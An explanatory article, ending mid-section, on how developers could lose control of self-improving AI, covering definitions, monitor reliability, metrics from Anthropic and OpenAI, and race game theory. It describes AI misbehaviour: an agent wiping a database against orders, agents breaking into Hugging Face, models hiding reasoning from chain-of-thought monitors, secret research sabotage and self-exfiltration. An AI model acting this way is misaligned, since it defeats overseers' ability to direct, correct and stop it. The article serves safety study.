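# Loss of control over self-improving AI: which developers are most likely to fail, and how a race could be prevented

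## What does it mean to lose control of self-improving AI?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems design and build their own successors, each better than the last at building the next one. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, at least not without unacceptable losses. A system could escape control without ever improving itself, and AI could in principle improve itself for years while people remained able to stop it. Researchers and AI companies discuss the two together because rapid self-improvement leaves people less time to notice a fault and makes the system harder to understand.

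### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. People usually quote that line without the condition, which an article on Gizmodo includes.

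In a passage reproduced on organism.earth, Good also said it was more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but that is little evidence against his reasoning. The first half of the reasoning is hard to dispute, since a machine that is better than people at everything is also better at designing machines. The explosion is the weaker step, because the ability to design a better machine doesn't determine how much better it will be or how long the work will take. Progress levels off if each improvement is harder to find than the last, but keeps accelerating if each one makes the next easier. Experiments also need compute, the processing power (mostly specialised chips) that companies use to train and run AI, and even a brilliant designer has to wait for an experiment to finish.

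*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop where people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society discussed this question. The participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and worth preparing for. They disagreed about whether AI progress was more likely to speed up or flatten out, and Toner and colleagues doubted that new data would settle the disagreement, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

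### From assistant to closed loop

Good went straight to the finished machine. Companies are handing over the work piece by piece, and it helps to separate three stages.

At first, AI assists people who still do the research themselves. Early chatbots wrote snippets of code, which programmers copied into their own files. One machine-learning researcher at the 2025 workshop said that on well-chosen tasks a model could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. Some observers think this is no stranger than the move from paper to spreadsheets.

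Next, AI does most of the research while people direct it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) describes an example from the company. Staff asked a team of AI agents to investigate whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared findings with one another. They got much further than two human researchers had in about a week, but the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

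The last stage is the closed loop, in which AI proposes, carries out, judges and adopts improvements to AI with no human involvement. The example here has to be hypothetical: a model would decide what its successor should look like, run the experiments, train the successor, judge it good enough and pass the job on to it. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Clark on the prospect of each new version of Claude, Anthropic's model, being built by the version before it. Anthropic said in June that it had not reached this point and that reaching it was not inevitable.

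The step into the closed loop is bigger than it looks because the part of a process that nobody has sped up limits the speed of the whole (Amdahl's law). If AI takes over a share *p* of the research and does it *s* times faster, the whole goes faster by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). So if people keep a tenth of the work and AI does the rest instantly, research goes only ten times faster. If AI takes over the last tenth too, only compute and the physical length of experiments limit the pace. But people see what is going on by doing that last tenth, so a bottleneck like human code review, which Anthropic has already found in its own work, is also a safeguard.

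### "Superhuman" at what?

Unlike Good's machine, which beats people at everything, actual systems beat them only at some things, usually tasks where a system can try, score itself and try again without waiting for human judgment. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model, while still passing the same checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code run four times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it run about 52 times as fast. The exact multiple depends on how inefficient the starting code is, but "superhuman" is a fair description of the model's skill at this task.

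The same models did less well at judging what research to do next. Anthropic's staff took 127 moments from real research sessions in which the human researcher had made a strong choice about the next step, and asked models for their own suggestions. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session had turned out, preferred the model's idea only about 20 per cent of the time. A likely reason is that the speed of code can be measured quickly, whereas it may take months to learn whether a line of research was worth starting, so models get far less practice at choosing research.

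The unevenness of AI's abilities matters because neither danger requires a machine that is better than people at everything. Self-improvement requires it to be better at building AI, while loss of control might require only enough skill at, for example, breaking into computers and hiding the traces.

### Two attempts at a definition

California's Senate Bill 53 lists loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers must identify and report, but there is no agreed definition of the term. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) limits it to cases where nobody controls one or more AI systems any longer and regaining control would be enormously costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a lower threshold, which is met when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

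Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, point out that the European wording, read literally, covers mishaps that already happen. For example, a coding agent recently wiped a production database after its user had told it to change nothing. Nobody could direct that agent reliably, but it had hardly escaped human control.

They proposed grading cases by severity (how many people an event harms and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for them to estimate the cost. They call an event that does less than about $1.4 billion of damage, such as the wiped database, a "deviation", and do not count it as loss of control. They took that threshold from a 2011 US government risk assessment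 and adjusted it for inflation. "Bounded" loss of control does more damage than that, but people can eventually end it. In one such scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow drastically, and engineers pull the systems offline while the AI resists. "Strict" loss of control is total and permanent, as in human extinction. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict.

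The two axes are less independent than they look, because Stix and colleagues had no good separate figures for persistence and used the same dollar estimate for both. Every scenario therefore falls on one diagonal line, and in practice the scheme grades by cost. It also doesn't fit well with a future in which people survive but never regain control. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, handles that case better by first asking whether regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. On this account, the impossible cases include the permanent marginalisation of humanity as well as extinction.

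In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) make the more basic criticism that the literature, including Stix and colleagues, describes the loss of control without first explaining what control is. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals would not have come about anyway. The last condition means that nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does.

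Control in this sense has four requirements. People must be able to set and change goals. They need a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. They need enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way, which Chin and colleagues call "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics. And the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole. In a company whose AI agents run most of its research, managers may keep every formal power to stop the agents and still lose control, because the agents produce more results than anyone can read. Sensing fails first, and the power to intervene is then of little use because nobody knows when to intervene.

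On this view, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Courts overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence have lost some control over their work, even though no AI controls them. Chin and colleagues also insist on asking who is in control, and at what level. A company might have firm control of its system while the government and the public have no control over it.

The definition is too broad to be a good trigger for an emergency plan. Its authors say that loss of control in this sense has existed for a long time and includes a firm overrating its AI coding tool. But the definition is better than the taxonomy for finding out how control fails, because it applies before there is any damage to count. Stix and colleagues run into the taxonomy's limit themselves when they call loss of control a "creeping problem", in which it may be hard to say when control was lost.

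### Sudden, gradual and voluntary loss

Developers could lose control quickly if an AI system copied its own parameters to computers outside the company, which researchers call self-exfiltration, and kept running there after the original was switched off. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, considers a slower loss of control more likely. Its *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes AI gradually gaining influence over social, economic and other decisions. Gruetzemacher gives the example of a society that depends on AI for so long that it loses the skills to manage without it, or can no longer agree to switch it off.

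People might also hand over control on purpose, without an AI having to deceive or overpower anyone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists deliberate decisions to release highly agentic systems, which pursue goals through their own actions, among the routes to loss of control. Some people may believe that AI ought to be free of human control, and others may want results that supervision would delay.

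For accidental loss of control, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt stock trading, since the trouble ends once something breaks the chain of events. An AI system that works against its operators will adapt to their actions, so stopping it takes a planned series of increasingly strong measures.

The hostile case usually starts from misalignment, which means that a system pursues aims or methods its developers did not intend. This requires neither malice nor consciousness. Sometimes developers reward the wrong thing. In one experiment described by Bengio and colleagues, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, without making the answers any more correct. A system can also learn the wrong lesson from the right reward. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when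 they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Self-improvement makes misalignment more dangerous because a misaligned system that helps build its successor might pass the fault on. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) describes this route.

### Whose control?

The organisations in question are mostly frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which build models at or near the highest capability available. They often use a new model in their own research before releasing it. Because of this internal deployment, control could first fail inside a company, where outsiders would see little of it.

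A developer's governance is how it decides how much risk to take and who can refuse. It includes rules, such as a safety framework that ties specific capabilities to specific safeguards, and security that prevents a thief, a careless employee or the model itself from moving the model elsewhere. It also includes outside scrutiny through audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Somebody must have the authority to stop a project and be able to use it even when stopping is expensive. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that there was no established mechanism for checking a developer's decision, before release, that a risk was acceptable.

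Good governance does not guarantee control, because control may not be possible. Some experts find even human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the abilities needed to escape control or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The chance that a given developer loses control is the chance that it builds a system capable of escaping, multiplied by the chance that it then fails to control that system. The chance of failure depends partly on the state of the science, which is much the same for everyone, and partly on the developer's own care. If the science offers no working method, the first developer to build such a system will almost certainly lose control of it, however well run the developer is. If good methods exist and are easy to apply, the danger comes from developers that don't use them. Even a reckless company is unlikely to lose control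 if it never gets near the frontier, because it is unlikely to build a system capable of escaping.

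## How could control slip as AI builds its successors, and how close is that?

An AI company could lose control of its AI systems without any single alarming event. People would review a shrinking share of the work, AI systems would check one another, and a fault in one model would pass to the next. The methods for detecting such faults could also become less reliable. Each of these changes has begun to some degree, though no company has AI that builds its successor without people.

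### How a fault could pass from one model to the next

Control could start to slip when AI writes more code than people can carefully review. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and by May Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that the company adopted. Anthropic expects its engineers to stop writing code and only review it. Once review is the bottleneck, a company can either hold the AI back or review less. A professor interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) predicted that "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means".

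The problem of checking AI-led research has already appeared in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a set of results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised fourteen others. The Rundown AI describes the episode in *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) and expects a surge of AI-led research to bring a similar burden. The burden could be heavier in AI research, because many results there can be checked only by rerunning an expensive experiment, while a mathematician can check a proof line by line.

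The natural remedy is to have AI do the checking. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer built on Claude reads proposed code changes before anyone merges them. The company ran it on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This is a real gain, since skilled engineers had missed those bugs, but people had written that code. If one copy of Claude writes code and another reviews it, both may overlook the same mistakes, making the review less reliable than it appears.

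A fault in one model can now spread to the next, because models help to train their successors. *An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes a common method in which developers, usually using an AI, score a model's behaviour against a written set of principles and reward it accordingly. Suppose the scoring model slightly overrates answers that sound certain. Its successor would learn to sound certain, and then score the model after that with a stronger bias of the same kind. This could happen without any system intending it, and each new model would rate as an improvement when scored by its predecessor.

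Ordinary testing might not expose the fault, since good behaviour in one respect doesn't guarantee it in another. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face's systems in 2026 followed a rule against manipulating people while crossing other limits. Anthropic worries that the rare misalignment in current models could compound, becoming more frequent and less well understood with each generation, until people lose control.

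Small risks add up over many generations. Suppose that each time a model builds its successor, there is a 3 per cent chance that the successor is worse in some dangerous way and nobody notices. The chance of getting through 20 generations safely is 0.97 to the power of 20, or about 54 per cent, so the chance of at least one undetected worsening is about 46 per cent. At 1 per cent per generation it would be about 18 per cent, and at 6 per cent it would be about 71 per cent.

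The 3 per cent is only an illustration, and the sum assumes that the generations are independent, which they probably wouldn't be. If every generation goes through the same tests, a blind spot in those tests affects all of them, so failures would tend to come together. For the same average risk, that makes 20 generations without a failure more likely, but a run with one failure is then likely to have several. The sum also leaves out repairs. Pachocki reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a new generation can remove faults as well as add them. The number of generations between dependable checks matters as much as the risk in each. Over five generations, a 3 per cent risk in each comes to only 14 per cent.

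### Why a model's reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide

One of the best ways to catch a hidden fault in a reasoning model is to read its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. This text may include a plan to cheat on a test, for example.

Whether a model writes out its reasoning honestly depends on how the developer trains it. If the developer rewards good answers and never rewards or punishes the reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. If the developer punishes bad thoughts, the model may learn to stop writing them down without changing its behavior. OpenAI has therefore tried not to train on the reasoning. It also hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users, mainly to avoid pressure to make it more presentable.

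Researchers knew early on that this might not last. In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, called it a "new and fragile opportunity". *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, agreed that monitors that read the reasoning are effective at catching misbehaviour, but warned that different training methods, different data or larger models might weaken them.

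By September 2026 Pachocki was reporting that OpenAI could rely on the method less and less, for three reasons. First, models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, so it is hard to keep the reasoning free from the same pressure. Second, models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it. Third, they can now do much more without writing their reasoning down, which leaves less for a monitor to read.

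His essay gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how far the decline has gone. But a chief scientist has little to gain from announcing that his company's main safety check is failing, which makes the claim more believable. Mixing reasoning with messages is especially problematic in automated research, where many agents constantly report to one another.

Pachocki thinks researchers may be able to repair the method, for example by training monitors that also look at a network's internal activity, and he wants automated research to focus on such inventions. He also argues that the best reason to keep training smarter models quickly is to defend against dangerous AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, objects that this is circular because it answers the danger of powerful AI with more powerful AI. The search for better monitors has the same problem, because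 if an AI system designs the monitor for its successor, people need an independent reason to trust the designer.

### Would an AI choose not to improve itself?

So far the AI has been a willing worker. The law professor Peter Salib thinks a sufficiently clever one would not be. The usual argument is that greater ability helps with almost any goal, so an AI that could improve itself would do so. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, replies that an AI thinking about a smarter successor is in the same position as people thinking about a smarter AI. It can't be sure that the successor will share its goals, and a more capable system with different goals is a threat. (He uses words such as "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-directed system would act.)

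An AI might try to avoid the danger by giving its successor the same goal. Salib uses the example of an AI that a factory owner trains to make paper clips. Its reward depends on the number of clips, but it learns to pursue bending metal into the shape of a clip. If it trains a successor on the same reward, the successor may discover that casting clips is faster and learn to pursue casting. The factory owner would be pleased, but the first AI would consider the metal wasted because its goal is bending. The first AI can't copy its goal into the successor because that goal is spread over billions of parameters that no one, including the AI itself, can interpret.

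Salib then asks which of three abilities an AI would acquire first: recognising the risk, improving itself, or aligning its successor with its own goals. He thinks recognising the risk is easiest, since most people can already understand it, and alignment is hardest, since nobody has managed it. He therefore expects that an AI of roughly human ability would see the danger and hold back, and that progress would level off until somebody solved alignment. If alignment turned out to be easy, AI systems would improve themselves freely, but people would probably have solved it too. He also doesn't think competition would force AI systems to race, because there might be only a few of them and they might be able to inspect one another's code before agreeing to stop.

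The comparison between people and AI is a good one, but it has little bearing on what companies are doing now. Salib writes about an agent that decides for itself whether to build a successor, while at Anthropic and OpenAI, people make that decision and give the agents tasks. Salib says in a footnote that his argument doesn't cover AI tools with no awareness of their own situation, though he calls the prospect that people might use them to improve AI a serious danger. He also argues that a system unaware of its goals would not know what to improve. But a company can tell it what to improve, as Anthropic does when it asks Claude to make training code run faster.

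The evidence so far also goes against his prediction. Progress has sped up as models have taken on more of the research, and there is no sign yet of a plateau. He could fairly answer that present systems are not yet the kind of agent he had in mind.

Even if Salib is right, AI's reluctance to improve itself would not be much comfort. He suggests that AI might save people from themselves by secretly blocking further progress, for example by corrupting researchers' data, adding bugs to their code and producing false results. But a company whose models sabotage its research can no longer direct or correct them, so it has already lost control. A misaligned AI would also struggle to pass on its goals, and successive models might drift in directions that neither people nor earlier models chose.

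### When improvement speeds itself up

A company has time to notice drift if each generation of AI takes years, but much less if each takes weeks. In a simple model where AI does all the research, the pace depends on *r*, the number of times capability doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Capability here means the amount of research that AI can do in a month. If *r* is 2, doubling the total research makes AI four times as capable. If *r* is 0.5, the total must quadruple to make AI twice as capable.

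To double capability, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. But after each doubling, AI does the research twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last.

| *r* | New research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
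|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times as much | 2 times as long | 1,023 years |
| 1 | 2 times as much | the same | 10 years |
| 2 | 1.41 times as much | 0.71 times as long | 3.3 years |

Improvement speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1, though AI keeps improving itself either way. A modest difference in *r* determines whether ten doublings, which would make AI about a thousand times as capable, happen explosively fast or take longer than anyone alive today will live. With *r* at 2, the formula predicts infinitely many doublings in less than three and a half years. That is impossible, so some limit outside the formula must eventually stop the acceleration.

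Compute is the obvious candidate for a bottleneck, since a laboratory with a thousand times as many researchers but the same number of chips would spend much of its time waiting for experiments to finish. OpenAI's September report on its own work, *Research acceleration* (2026), calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks disappear. Pachocki goes further and sees new algorithms largely as discoveries that researchers make while trying to use more compute.

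The formula can account for this. Suppose that, with a fixed stock of chips, doubling AI's capability makes research only 1.41 times as fast, rather than twice as fast. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much research as the last, so the two factors cancel out and growth is steady instead of explosive. If *r* is 1, growth slows down.

This is the best objection to a rapid explosion, but it doesn't rule one out. Companies keep adding to their stock of chips, and AI can find ways to learn more from each experiment or to run the same experiment with less compute. *r* is also hard to measure, because the number of researchers, the supply of chips and the help from AI have all grown together. Even a steady pace could be too fast for safety work if each doubling takes only a few months.

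### What Anthropic and OpenAI have measured

Most of the evidence about how much of the work of building AI is already done by AI comes from the companies. Anthropic's eightfold rise in code is the most striking of its June figures but the least informative, because it counts lines and doesn't measure their value. The company says the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March it asked 130 research staff how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with using no AI, and the median answer was four times as much. Anthropic thinks that is too high as well, and METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, has found that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

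Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76 per cent in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. In the safety experiment in which agents studied how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one, Anthropic measured how much of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best performance each team closed. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent in about a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent with 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. However, the problem had a clear score, which suits AI particularly well.

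The Rundown AI reports that Claude was leading 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leading" means that Claude completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 working days for every day that a person worked. Kahn describes this as more than three days of "research output", but the figure measures only running time, and an agent can run for eight hours without making progress. People stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful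 tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of the agents' work.

A second report followed in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The Rundown AI gives its main results:

- Agents completed 46 per cent of delegated tasks in the two-to-four-hour range without human help in October, up from 23 per cent in March.
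- For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent.
- Agents ran for an average of 5.7 working days per researcher per day, eleven times as much as before.
- In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would in theory give up 40 per cent of their team's staff in return for three months' access to the best agents.

Part of the rise in success may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed between March and October. The averages also hide large differences between tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of difficult coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. The agents' success at checking training runs is good for productivity but less clearly good for control, because watching a training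 run is one way people find out that something has gone wrong.

Both companies also use AI to judge whether AI has succeeded. A Claude model assesses Anthropic's coding sessions, Claude's ratings feed into the company's estimate of how much work Claude leads, and OpenAI uses an AI classifier to score the tasks in its September report. Using AI is the only practical way to assess so many sessions. But if the ratings are too generous, the published figures will be too high, and a new model that is better at making its work sound successful will appear to be better at research.

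### METR's outside estimate

Using more AI does not necessarily mean making faster progress. The best evidence on progress comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, examined internal data on model performance, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that METR accepted no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

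METR compared Anthropic's rates of improvement on an index that combines the results of many benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability. It found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current speed-up in AI progress. It tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, which would mean AI alone has made progress roughly 1.7 times as fast. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

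The estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this drop may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. METR also had no control group, so it had to judge from several kinds of indirect evidence how much of the change came from AI. In addition, benchmarks consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, at which AI improves fastest.

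Readers can't fully check METR's reasoning either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where it had relied on hidden evidence, so its estimate deserves more weight than a company's account of itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. In November, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

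The speedup is smaller in the figures that measure AI progress more directly. Engineers merge eight times as much code, staff believe they produce four times as much, and the models improve about twice as fast. The comparison is rough because the periods and methods differ, but this is what one would expect if AI had sped up some parts of research far more than others. Even a doubling gives a company's safety staff half as long to prepare for any given level of capability.

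### What researchers expected

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, mostly from universities and leading AI companies. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then gradually takes over research. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

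They disagreed about what would happen after that. Most of those at leading companies saw a fairly clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Sixteen of the 25 expressed some technical doubt about explosive growth. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews, and data in five.

It isn't obvious which group to trust. People inside the companies have seen progress that outsiders haven't, and one former employee said that earlier objections had turned out to be false. But true believers are more likely to join these companies, which also need to impress investors. Academics have heard many failed predictions about AI, and one said that in academia a researcher who doesn't criticise seems not to know enough. Events since the interviews have favoured the companies' view of how AI would develop, but not yet their view of what it would lead to.

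We can't infer from the numbers what AI researchers in general believe, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people partly for their interest in the subject, and those who accepted may have been the most concerned. One author identified the themes alone, and Claude helped sort the answers into categories. The reasons people gave are more valuable than the totals. Fifteen people distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and usually expected having ideas to be harder for AI. A few thought the hard part would be telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce any number of ideas.

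### Can AI choose and invent as well as carry out?

How near the closed loop is probably depends most on whether AI can supply good research ideas. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done instead. Its best model's suggestion beat the human choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. But the models did much worse against strong human choices. So at that point they could give a useful second opinion, but could not yet replace a good researcher who was choosing well.

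Anthropic argues that great new ideas arrive years apart, and that in between researchers mostly make things bigger, see what breaks and fix it. If so, AI could build its successors without people even if it isn't especially inventive. AI also shows signs of catching up with people in inventiveness. When OpenAI researchers discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited those ideas to people, but they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One of them had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

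One researcher at a leading company told Field and colleagues that the crucial threshold for self-improvement is a model's ability to evaluate its own answers, because human time would then no longer be a constraint. Companies could stop having people evaluate models' work before models reach that threshold, if the models' reports on that work are convincing and nobody has time to repeat the experiments.

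## Why does competition push developers to take more risk?

When developers race, they build AI as fast as possible and accept more risk because a rival might succeed first. This leaves them less time to check their AI systems' work. A company can sincerely fear losing control of its AI and still race, since slowing down makes its own accident less likely but a rival's victory more likely. Researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when the fear of losing the race outweighs the fear of losing control. They can't use these models to estimate how likely a disaster is, but they can identify which facts and beliefs the decision depends on.

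### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each deciding how much safety to give up for speed. Much of the later work builds on this model.

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and µ.
- *s* is the team's level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
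- A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. Safety can change the score by at most 1, so a large µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.
- *e* is enmity, from 0 to 1. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. At *e* = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

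Suppose two teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, and one lowers its safety level *s* by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But it also loses ε/2, because the half of races it would have won anyway are now riskier. It stops lowering its safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = µ/(2*e*). With *n* teams, this level is *s* = µ/(*ne*), up to a maximum of 1.

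If µ and *e* are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Because both teams cut safety by the same amount, each still wins half the time, as it would if both had taken every precaution. But if both teams were at full safety, either could improve its chances of winning by cutting safety a little. A safety level of 0.5 for both is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

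Extra teams make things worse because each team then expects to win less often, and so loses less by making its own victory dangerous. With five teams, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. Lower enmity helps because losing hurts less. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (µ) | Teams know nothing | Each team knows its own capability | Everyone knows everyone's capability |
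|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

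### Knowing how close a rival is

The least intuitive result in the table is that risk is lowest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes instead from a close contest. If the leader is ahead by Δ and has safety level *s*, the second team can overtake only by making its own safety lower by Δ. It therefore compares *s* − Δ, the value of winning that way, with *s*(1 − *e*), the value of letting the leader win. The two are equal when the leader's safety is Δ/*e*, and if the leader is any more careful than that, the second team will try to pass it. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a margin of 0.2, the leader keeps a safety level of only 0.2, so it still wins but with an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

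In this model the team with the best score always wins. Real research involves luck, so *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds a number *m* for how decisive a small lead is. A team that is 0.1 ahead wins 52 per cent of the time when *m* is 1, 65 per cent when *m* is 6 and 99 per cent when *m* is 50. Races where a small lead is more decisive are usually more dangerous, because cutting a corner is more likely to change who wins.

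Their result also corrects the earlier one about information. When capabilities are public, teams that find they are far apart compete less, but teams that find they are close cut safety drastically. In the main worked example, the cuts to safety outweigh the reduced competition only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

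Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated how many long-range missiles it had, without offering proof, and the United States, believing it was behind, built its own quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Sputnik publicly showed that the two countries were close in space technology, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues picked these cases to fit their model, so the cases show that the mechanism is possible but not how often it operates.

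A laggard's behaviour also depends on how bad it thinks losing would be. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that a lagging state facing a moderately hostile rival doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. When enmity is high, a wide gap is more dangerous than a narrow one, because a desperate laggard will take the risk while still behind.

AI companies publish benchmark scores, so they know roughly how close they are to one another. Whether that is dangerous depends on how decisive a small lead would be. Self-improvement could make it very decisive, because if progress accelerates, a lead of a few months could grow until no rival could close it. A small lead is worth much less if progress levels off and the followers catch up. So a developer that expects an intelligence explosion has a stronger reason to race than one that doesn't, even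 if both are equally worried about losing control.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* said that everyone may be safer if all the companies slow down, but any company that slows down alone risks losing to its competitors. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had just signed a petition acknowledging that no company could slow down alone.

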